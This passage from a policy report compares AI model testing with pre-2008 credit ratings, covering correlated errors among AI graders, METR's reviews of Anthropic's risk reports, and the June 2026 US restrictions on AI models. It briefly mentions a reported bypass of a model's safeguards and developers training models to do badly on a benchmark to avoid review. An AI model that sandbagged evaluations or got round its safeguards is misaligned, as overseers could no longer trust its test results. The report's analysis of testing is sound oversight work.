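For example, suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and randomly otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and randomly otherwise. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other one does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 12.65 in total on average, compared with 12.71 if both use their own evaluators.

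The loss comes from the second hire. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the weakest applicant first, the second firm has to choose from the same bad list. Its own evaluator would assess the applicants independently and might well notice the best one, whom the first firm passed over.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, this can happen however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, provided the algorithm is only somewhat better than they are. In the example, an algorithm that was right 60% of the time would raise the total to 13, so sharing it would be worthwhile. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

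The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI testing, because two firms can't hire the same person, whereas two testers can both reject the same model. The more general lesson is that a fresh assessment can add information that a copy of a slightly better one can't.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap. The overlap matters because two testers that use different AI graders might expect to make different errors.

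*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models in three sets of results, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models were also more likely to share their mistakes.

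Some of that last pattern could come from errors in the tests. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. But wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since many of the models that agreed were not especially accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how this overlap affects a majority vote. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models picked the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

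Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a task closer to grading. They asked 15 models from five families, such as might come from five different companies, to judge whether claims were true. They were interested in "false agreement", which happens when two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability of false agreement is

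p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The calculation is the same as for two bonds in a CDO, except that the two probabilities can differ. Suppose one grader accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the better grader errs only when the weaker one does, 5% get past both, and the weaker grader catches nothing that the better one missed.

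Choosing graders from different families made their errors less correlated but had little effect on the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgments from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This happens because, under the formula, two inaccurate graders will often accept the same false claim by chance, even if they have little in common.

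Using probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their written answers, cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. All of the reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. A tester may therefore gain more from a more accurate grader than from a second grader made by another company.

Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated opinions, nine opinions are worth two independent ones if the correlation is about 0.44.

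None of these studies tested government bodies, whose human experts may notice things that AI graders miss. But the findings are a reason to doubt that CAISI and UK AISI would give two independent opinions if both relied heavily on AI graders.

### What METR could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how an outside assessor can come to share a developer's mistakes. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company did not intend.

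Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

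Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Reviewers in this position can find bad arguments, but they can't learn from the report about a dangerous ability that the company's tests failed to bring out. Their position is a little like that of the CDO analysts who took the mortgage ratings as given, except that Jurkovic and colleagues said plainly how weak the evidence was.

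METR did better when it had evidence of its own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

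By November METR had much more access, but its readers could see little of what it saw. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a longer assessment the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but another expert who doubts those conclusions can't check the removed evidence for mistakes.

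### Who would notice a mistake

This difficulty is greater for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. A mistake in the benchmark could affect the classification of every model until someone inside the agencies noticed it.

Publishing the benchmark would not be enough to prevent this. Moody's published its method for rating mortgage pools and OFHEO published its stress test, and both failed anyway. Many readers shared their assumption about house prices, and the arrangers who studied the agencies' methods most closely used them to get the ratings they wanted.

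Secrecy did not help the agencies either. Investors could not object to Moody's looser Aaa limit for CDOs because the company never told them about it. OFHEO's test was easier to study because its method was published, and after the crash economists could rebuild it and show what was wrong with it.

A benchmark needs critics who can read it and who gain nothing from a high or low score. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centers for this job. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. But they have close ties to the agencies they would be checking. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The centers would be more likely to catch a technical mistake than to challenge an assumption that the whole department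 shares.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a different check on private AI auditors, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would follow government-approved standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own measures of safety instead of using the ones a company prefers. This would make results from different auditors harder to compare, but the auditors would be less likely to miss the same problem.

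A single tester can also use more than one method. Jackson and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the risk from an AI model. One traces particular routes to disaster and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. The other links the steps in a network of probabilities, which analysts update as they get new evidence. If the two gave very different answers, the tester would know that at least one was wrong. It is not yet clear how best to use several such models together.

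Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave AI graders pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A grader that accepts both must be wrong about one. If a grader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and the test can't detect the mistake. A grader trained to be consistent will mostly make this kind of mistake, so it may pass the test and still be unreliable.

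Sharing raw evidence can also expose mistakes that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The company found those while gathering transcripts for METR, and they led it to the fourth incident. Its later, much larger search found no other incidents as serious as the four.

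### Five developers and one tester

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Five developers each have one dangerous model. Each model gets one test, which has a 0.1 probability of missing the danger and clearing the model. Developers release the models that pass and hold back the others.

If the developers use separate testers whose mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. The probability that all five pass is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If a single verdict covers all five models, either they all pass or none does, so both probabilities are 0.1.

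In an intermediate case, there is a 30% chance that all five testers have the same blind spots and reach the same verdict, and a 70% chance that their mistakes are independent. The correlation between any two testers' mistakes is then 0.3, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of AI models.

| | At least one dangerous model passes | All five pass | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
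| Separate testers, independent mistakes | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Separate testers, correlation of 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| One shared verdict | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On average, half a dangerous model gets through in every case. Sharing a tester only makes the mistakes happen together.

Sharing one tester is an advantage if one release is enough to cause the harm. Once any of the five models that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is released, releasing the other four adds little to the danger. Separate testers with independent mistakes are then about four times as likely as a shared tester to let the disaster happen.

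A shared tester is worse than separate testers if the harm comes from many failures at once, as it did in finance. If banks and hospitals use models from all five developers and one model has a dangerous weakness, its customers can switch to another. But if all five do, nobody has a safe model to switch to. This is 10,000 times as likely with a shared tester as with separate testers whose mistakes are independent. It is only about three times as likely if the separate testers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, so even a moderate correlation removes most of the protection that separate testers offer.

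The example assumes that a shared tester is as accurate as the separate ones. A government body with more money and access to secret information might miss the danger only 5% of the time, which would halve both of its probabilities. A shared tester that missed the danger 30% of the time would still be less likely than the independent testers to clear at least one dangerous model, but it would clear 1.5 of them on average, three times as many as the independent testers would.

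It also assumes that all five models are dangerous. If only one is dangerous, that model passes with probability 0.1 under every arrangement. A real government body would also examine each model separately, so some of its mistakes would affect only one model. Its results would therefore fall between the first and last rows of the table, and choosing between one tester and several matters less than those rows suggest.

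The example leaves out what testers can learn from one another. If one independent tester misses the danger in its model, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of the other four finds it in its own model. A warning from that tester could prompt the first to retest its model before release, but only if confidentiality or classification rules allowed it to share its finding. A shared tester that misses the danger in all five models gets no such warning, but if it learns of its mistake in some other way, it can correct its method once and retest all five.

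## How much legal weight do AI test results carry?

In the United States, an AI test result has almost no formal legal force. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer whose model meets the government's threshold may still release it. According to its text in the Federal Register, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't use it to sue over a wrong classification. But within weeks of signing the order, the administration had kept two companies' newest models from most of their customers.

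### Two restrictions in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred every foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in the group's lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

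According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later called the document describing the technique "the Amazon report".

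Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This result did not protect the company from the directive. An AAA rating, by contrast, kept its legal advantages until the rating agency itself withdrew it.

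Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 had come back earlier, but only for partners the government did not name. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the department's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releases of current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

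OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview on June 26. The government had to approve each customer, and only about 20 partners got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected such severe limits. It said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

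No test result is publicly known to have triggered either restriction. The classified benchmark is very unlikely to have done so, because the order gave the agencies until August 1 to develop it. Another company's report seems to have triggered the restriction in Anthropic's case. Neither OpenAI nor the government has named a finding that led to the limits on GPT-5.6.

Tests may have mattered more when the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI researchers tested it. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch as long as further testing raised no concerns. But the reported reasons for lifting the restrictions on Anthropic's models were the company's promises and a new estimate of the risk that the wrong people would get the models. A good test result may have been necessary, but nobody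 outside the process can say what score would have been enough.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who can have early access and when it can be released to the public. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI may have agreed to its limits voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

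Conner's think tank often opposes the administration, but the argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the two restrictions as proof.

The government says that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve releases. The Congressional Research Service described the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats both restrictions as uses of the voluntary system, but the Commerce Department based its directive to Anthropic on export control law, not the order, and could have done so if the order had never existed.

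Court papers give some support to the critics. On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 of the records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of them are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. No model name appears in the index, so the link to GPT-5.6 is an inference. But officials were evidently clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules for it. The government is right that clearing customers differs from approving a release, but the difference is small when nobody else may use the model.

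The legal footing is also uncertain. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through the order, because licensing would have required an existing or new statute. Export control law is an existing statute, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review called it a strained fit. The directive seems to have relied on the idea that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it. The essay expresses doubt that this applies merely because a model could produce such technology. Listing the models as controlled items would have been more direct, but the administration had rescinded the rule creating that category in May 2025.

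"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but what happened to Anthropic was closer to a recall. An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they have to show and usually lets them appeal. Anthropic had neither stated requirements nor a way to appeal. The company supports a power to block unsafe models if a law sets out a transparent and fair procedure. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He adds in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

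Regulators who wrote credit ratings into bank rules let the ratings replace their own judgment. American officials in 2026 still made their own decisions about AI models, and could restrict one that had tested well or allow one for reasons unrelated to its score. This discretion limits the damage a bad test can do, but it also gives developers less reason to care whether the test is accurate, since a good result may not help them.

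### Laws that reward a favorable verdict

Some lawmakers have tried to define the legal effect of favorable test results. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given developers with a certificate a defense against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill failed, but Connecticut has gone ahead with a pilot in which certification helps a company in court.

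Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies some legal credit for testing without requiring a certificate. It offers a defense to a company that finds its own violation through adversarial testing, or through internal review while largely following a recognized risk framework such as NIST's. A company therefore benefits from looking for problems, whereas under a certificate system it benefits when its assessor reports none.

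A certificate that reduces a developer's liability can be worth far more to the developer than the test behind it. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A certificate that halves that chance is worth $5 million a year, so the developer would have reason to pay $1 million for it even if the assessor learned nothing from the test.

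It therefore matters a lot how much legal protection a certificate gives the developer. If the certificate is only one piece of evidence that the developer was careful, the injured person's lawyers can show the court that the assessment was superficial, and a certificate from a careless assessor loses much of its value. If the certificate blocks the lawsuit altogether, a bad one protects the developer as well as a good one, and the court never hears the evidence that might have exposed the bad assessment.

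Government purchasing could have a similar effect. If federal agencies began to require a pass from CAISI, developers would need one to win federal contracts. A purchasing rule is easier to change than a liability law, though, and it leaves private customers free to disregard the result.

### Which way the incentives point

Bond issuers sought ratings because unrated bonds were hard to sell. AI developers, by contrast, would usually prefer to score just below the threshold for the "covered frontier model" label, or not to be scored at all, because the label brings a review of up to 30 days.

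| Verdict | What follows from it | What the seller wants |
|---|---|---|
| AAA rating | Banks need less capital to hold the bond | The highest grade, from whichever agency will give it |
| Covered frontier model | Government review, and a say in who gets the model early | A low score, or no test |
| Certificate with a liability shield | Protection in lawsuits | A pass, from whichever assessor will give it |

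The cost of being covered depends on timing. If a model would earn $20 million a day, a 30-day delay costs $600 million in sales, or more if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. If the developer had planned to spend that month on its own tests, the review costs it little. But according to press accounts that Protect Democracy cites, the framework adds a burden by restricting even the company's own employees from using the model during the review.

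A developer that wanted a low score could submit an early version of the model, or train it to do badly on tasks like those in the benchmark. It could also avoid the review by publishing the model for anyone to download, because the framework reportedly excludes open models. This loophole would exempt the releases that are hardest to reverse. Most leading American developers wouldn't give away their best models just to save a month, because they would lose too much money. But a developer that already planned an open release has no reason to ask for a test.

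The label might also appeal to a company that sells security tools. It amounts to an official finding that the company's model is among the best in the world at hacking, a skill that is also useful for defending networks. The order directs agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and early partners may become long-term customers.

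Because of the June directive, a developer that refuses a test now also has to consider that the government might pull its model from the market later. This gives it a reason to cooperate, but cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had given government testers access before the launch.

On balance, the covered label is much less likely than an AAA rating to create demand for lenient verdicts, because no developer needs the label to sell its products. A certificate with a liability shield would create that demand. If several private assessors could issue it, developers would have the same reason to shop for a verdict that arrangers had. If only a government body could issue it, developers could not shop around, but they would have a stronger reason to lobby that body.

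### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the crisis, governments tried to undo seventy years of reliance on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace those references with its own standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, published principles for ending "mechanistic" reliance, in which a rating automatically determines what a firm must do. It asked large banks to assess the credit risk of everything they hold, and accepted that small firms could not do as much.

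Removing references to ratings from the rules was fairly easy, but finding a replacement took years. The SEC did not finish removing ratings from its main money market fund rule until 2015. For national banks, the Comptroller of the Currency used to require that a bond have an investment-grade rating. Now each bank must judge for itself whether the issuer has an adequate capacity to pay what it promised. A bank may still look at ratings but may not rely on them alone.

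Capital requirements needed a number, not a judgment. In place of the 2001 rule for securitized bonds, federal banking regulators adopted a formula. It begins with the capital a bank would need if it owned the loans in the pool directly, usually 8% of their value. It then raises this figure as borrowers fall seriously behind. If K is the starting figure and W is the share of the pool in serious trouble, the adjusted figure is

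(1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W.

With 10% of the loans in trouble, the adjusted figure is 0.9 × 8% + 0.5 × 10%, or 12.2% of the pool. A bank needs a dollar of capital for every dollar it holds in a tranche that is entirely below this level. The requirement falls quickly for tranches further above this level, down to a fixed minimum.

The table applies both rules to $100 million of each bond, assuming that no borrowers are behind yet and that the underlying loans carry the usual 8%.

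| Bond | Capital under the 2001 rule | Capital under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AAA tranche that covers the top 80% of a mortgage pool | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| BBB tranche that takes losses between 4% and 7% of the pool | $8 million | $100 million |
| AAA tranche of a CDO made from such BBB tranches | $1.6 million | $100 million |

The formula closes the most harmful loophole, since pooling BBB tranches no longer reduces the capital required to hold them. Required capital also rises when borrowers fall behind, even if no rating agency has acted. If 30% of the borrowers fell seriously behind, the capital for the top mortgage tranche would rise from $1.6 million to about $13.6 million.

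But the formula counts only borrowers who are already in trouble, so a new pool of reckless loans can start out with the same requirement as a new pool of ordinary ones. In 2006, the difference between those pools was what mattered. Every bank also uses the same formula, so regulators have replaced three agencies' similar models with a single one of their own. The formula protects against a shared error mainly by setting high requirements for the tranches that are easiest to misjudge. An AI regulator that wanted to stop relying on one test would face the same choice between asking each company to use its own judgment, which many can't do well, and writing another common measure into law.

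### Where ratings stayed

One part of the Dodd-Frank reform failed almost at once. It ended the agencies' exemption from liability for ratings that appear in the official documents for a bond sale, and the agencies responded by refusing to let sellers include their ratings. Because an SEC rule required sellers of securitized bonds to disclose those ratings, new public sales of these bonds stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the rule, and it later extended that promise indefinitely. Congress had tried to make the agencies liable for their mistakes while the market still depended on their ratings, so the agencies could defeat the change by refusing consent.

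Even the Federal Reserve went back to ratings in 2020, when it used them to decide which corporate and securitized bonds qualified for its pandemic lending programs. It needed a standard it could apply to thousands of bonds within weeks, and nothing else was available. Many private contracts and investment funds still use ratings for similar reasons, as do bank capital rules in most other countries.

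The largest gap in Section 939A is American life insurance, because the section binds federal agencies and the states regulate insurers. The NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities in 2009, but for most other bonds, the capital an insurer must hold still depends on the rating. Insurers have since moved into private loans, many of which carry a "private letter rating" that only the borrower and the investors can see. The number of privately rated securities that insurers reported nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023, to more than 8,000.

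The private ratings for a sample of these securities were, on average, almost three notches higher than the assessments by the NAIC's own analysts. The difference doesn't show which were right, and the sample was small. But higher private ratings are what one would expect if insurers valued a lower capital charge more than an accurate grade, as McGuire had warned the SEC in 1995.

In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that insurers' use of smaller agencies could inflate ratings. The following month Colm Kelleher, chairman of UBS, compared the trend to the shopping for subprime ratings before 2008 and spoke of a "looming systemic risk". UBS competes with some of the private lenders he was criticizing, but it also lost heavily on CDOs. Secrecy makes the problem harder to judge than it was in 2007, when anyone could look up a mortgage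 bond's rating and compare it with how the loans were doing.

The NAIC still uses private ratings in its rules but can now overrule them. Since January 2026, its analysts can challenge a rating that looks at least three notches too generous, and after a review the insurer may have to hold more capital. The analysts only have to assess bonds whose ratings look wrong. A law that gave AI certificates legal weight could include a similar power from the start, letting a regulator suspend the legal effect of a certificate it doubted without repealing the law or recalling every certified model.

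## Would more assessors have caught the error?

An NAIC analyst who challenges a private rating gives a second opinion on it. Having more agencies compete to rate the same bonds is a broader version of this remedy, but competing agencies had already rated most of the mortgage securities that failed. Policymakers have long favored such competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes the head of a mutual fund trade group, who told the Senate that "robust competition" was the best way to keep ratings reliable.

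### Most of the securities had two ratings or more

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted the ratings on about 30,000 securities, mostly mortgage bonds, that 534 CDOs had bought. Of these securities, 59% had ratings from two agencies, 27% from all three, and only 6% from one. The rest had none.

The second rating usually matched the first. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to 70% of the securities they both rated, and S&P and Fitch agreed on 81% of theirs.

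On the raw numbers, extra ratings look useless or worse.

| Ratings when issued | Share downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|
| One | 12.8% |
| Two | 16.2% |
| Three | 21.8% |

The securities in these figures differed in more than their number of ratings. Most of those with one rating came from 2004 and 2005, before the worst loans, and issuers may have sought more ratings for bonds that were harder to judge. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared securities of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among downgraded securities, those with one rating also fell 2.7 notches further than those with three.

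The gap for AAA securities was 13.8 points, but in another version of the same test it was only 7.7 points and could have been due to chance. Going from two ratings to three made little consistent difference.

S&P had rated about 70% of the securities with only one rating. Its model for CDOs of corporate debt shows how a second opinion can help. The model assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, so that an airline's default did not make a retailer's more likely. Analysts at Wachovia called this assumption "outdated and implausible". In December 2005, after changing its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 CDOs on watch for possible downgrade. Fourteen of the 18 CDOs had ratings from S&P alone. A second agency with a stricter assumption would probably have required larger cushions against losses.

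The evidence stops in January 2008, before most of the AAA downgrades. It also uses downgrades to identify bad ratings, so an agency that was slow to admit its mistakes would look accurate. Griffin and colleagues looked at defaults instead and found that AAA CDO tranches with two ratings did worse than those with one. A second rating may have corrected for leniency specific to one agency in mortgage securities, but not for the errors both agencies shared in CDO ratings.

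### What happened as Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied how a new competitor affects the agencies already in the market. Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare Moody's and S&P's ratings in industries where Fitch grew quickly with their ratings in industries where it grew slowly.

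S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained more market share. The effect on individual bonds was small. A one-standard-deviation rise in Fitch's share went with a rating one notch higher for about one bond in 17. But ratings became less informative. The link between ratings and bond yields was a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share than in those where it had a small one.

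The largest change was in how well S&P's ratings predicted default. In one version of the test, where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

Rating shopping can't easily explain the rise in ratings. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the company pays, so a company can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation worth less to the agencies. Ratings rose most for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating.

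Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. Accounting figures predicted defaults equally well in industries where Fitch was strong and in those where it wasn't, so defaults in its strong industries were not unusually hard to foresee. These checks make that explanation less likely but can't rule out every hidden difference between industries. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the question with other controls for this problem.

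The effect may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the Canadian agency DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn cite S&P's entry into the rating of insurance companies, where A.M. Best had been the only rater, as a case in which competition made ratings more informative. They also cite research that found good effects from competition among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice.

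### Weaker raters and a useful second opinion

Competition can make each agency worse even if a second rating still helps investors. Becker and Milbourn measured how the agencies' standards changed as a rival grew, while Benmelech and Dlugosz compared securities that had more or fewer ratings under whatever standards applied at the time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone agency passes 10% of bad bonds by mistake. A rival arrives, both agencies loosen their standards to win business, and each now passes 20%. If their mistakes are independent, an investor who requires both approvals will accept only 4% of bad bonds, down from 10%. An investor who requires just one approval will accept 36%.

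Even requiring both approvals doesn't help the investor if the agencies make the same mistakes too often. Once the correlation between their mistakes exceeds 0.375, more than 10% of bad bonds get both approvals, and the investor would have been better off with the lone agency. S&P and Moody's raised this correlation when they adjusted their CDO ratings towards those of whichever agency was more lenient.

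### Warnings from outside the rating agencies

Some useful second opinions came from people who did not rate bonds. In January 2006 the data firm Markit launched the ABX indexes, which track the price of insuring mortgage securities against default. Each index covers securities with the same rating that were issued in the same half-year, and it falls when insuring them becomes more expensive.

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the index for BBB- securities dropped in November 2006, after Moody's and S&P put parts of a single deal on watch. It dropped again in December, when two subprime lenders closed. In early 2007 some dealers began selling BBB- bonds at a discount. GlobalCapital's *ABX Crumbles On Double Dose Of Bad News* reported that this was the first time that had happened since the market for such insurance began. By February 27, more than four months before the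 mass downgrades, the index for recent BBB securities had fallen by a third.

The index turned out to be too high. By September 25, 2008, the BBB indexes for the two halves of 2006 had fallen to about 9 and 5.

The other warning came in October 2006, when Moody's sister company, Economy.com, forecast that the median price of an existing home would fall 3.6% in 2007, the first full-year fall since the Great Depression, as the Associated Press reported. The company raised the figure to 6.6% in June 2007 and 7.7% in September, according to Calculated Risk's *Moody's forecasts house prices to fall* (2007). Prices eventually fell much further, but even the first forecast was outside the range that Fitch's model could handle.

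Other forecasters disagreed at the time. A Boston Fed brief, using data up to October 2006, noted that house prices had rarely fallen in a state that was not in recession. It suggested that the national index could keep rising well into 2007, though it stressed how hard turning points are to predict. An analyst at Moody's could have cited a respectable source for either view. But even an uncertain forecast of falling prices was a good reason to test what a fall would do to the ratings.

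The agencies had also issued warnings themselves. Alexander and Ahmad report in *Ratings under fire* that by late 2006 all three had said publicly that the subprime loans of 2005 and 2006 were getting worse. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations dated the first public warnings from Moody's and S&P to 2003.

### Why the ratings stayed the same

Moody's had a reason for not following market prices. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Rebuffs Criticism It Lags The Market* describes a study in which Moody's found that gaps between its ratings and market prices tended to narrow within a year, mostly because the prices moved. An agency that copied every price swing would issue many false alarms and tell investors nothing they couldn't learn from the price.

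Doubting the ABX in particular was also somewhat reasonable, because it was barely a year old and its BBB- index recovered part of its losses in March 2007. But caution about downgrades makes more sense for companies than for mortgage pools. A needless downgrade can push a struggling company into default by making its loans more expensive, but it doesn't change the interest that homeowners in an existing pool pay.

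When the index fell, the agencies could also have responded without downgrading anything, by not giving AAA ratings to new CDOs full of BBB mortgage tranches until they had retested their assumptions. That would have cost them fees in a record market, and nobody could require it. Congress had barred the SEC from regulating rating methods, and no rule required an agency to explain why its ratings differed so much from the price of insurance or from a sister company's forecast.

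After the first fall in the ABX and a run of trading losses, Goldman Sachs executives decided in December 2006 to reduce the firm's subprime holdings. The firm then earned record mortgage profits in the first quarter of 2007, mainly from bets that the market would decline. In a December 2006 email, Goldman vice president Fabrice Tourre proposed focusing sales on "buy and hold rating-based buyers" because sophisticated hedge funds would be betting the same way as Goldman. The warning from falling prices made no difference to buyers who relied on ratings until the ratings changed.

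Ratings still moved markets in July 2007, after the ABX had been falling for months. The Dow Jones index lost 148 points on the day of the first mass downgrades, and The Washington Times (2007) attributed the fall to the agencies' announcements.

The rating agencies could not have prevented most of the damage by acting on the ABX index, because arrangers had sold the mortgage securities of 2005 and most of those from 2006 before the index first fell sharply. The fall did come early enough to inform the ratings of the 2007 CDOs, which were the hardest to defend.

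### An agency with different customers

The ABX differed from the ratings in both method and incentives, since traders lost their own money if they were wrong. An agency paid by investors has different incentives but still produces ratings. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a firm that charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk. Moody's deliberate preference for stable ratings could explain part of the delay, but Moody's still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia controlled for this. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers by risk.

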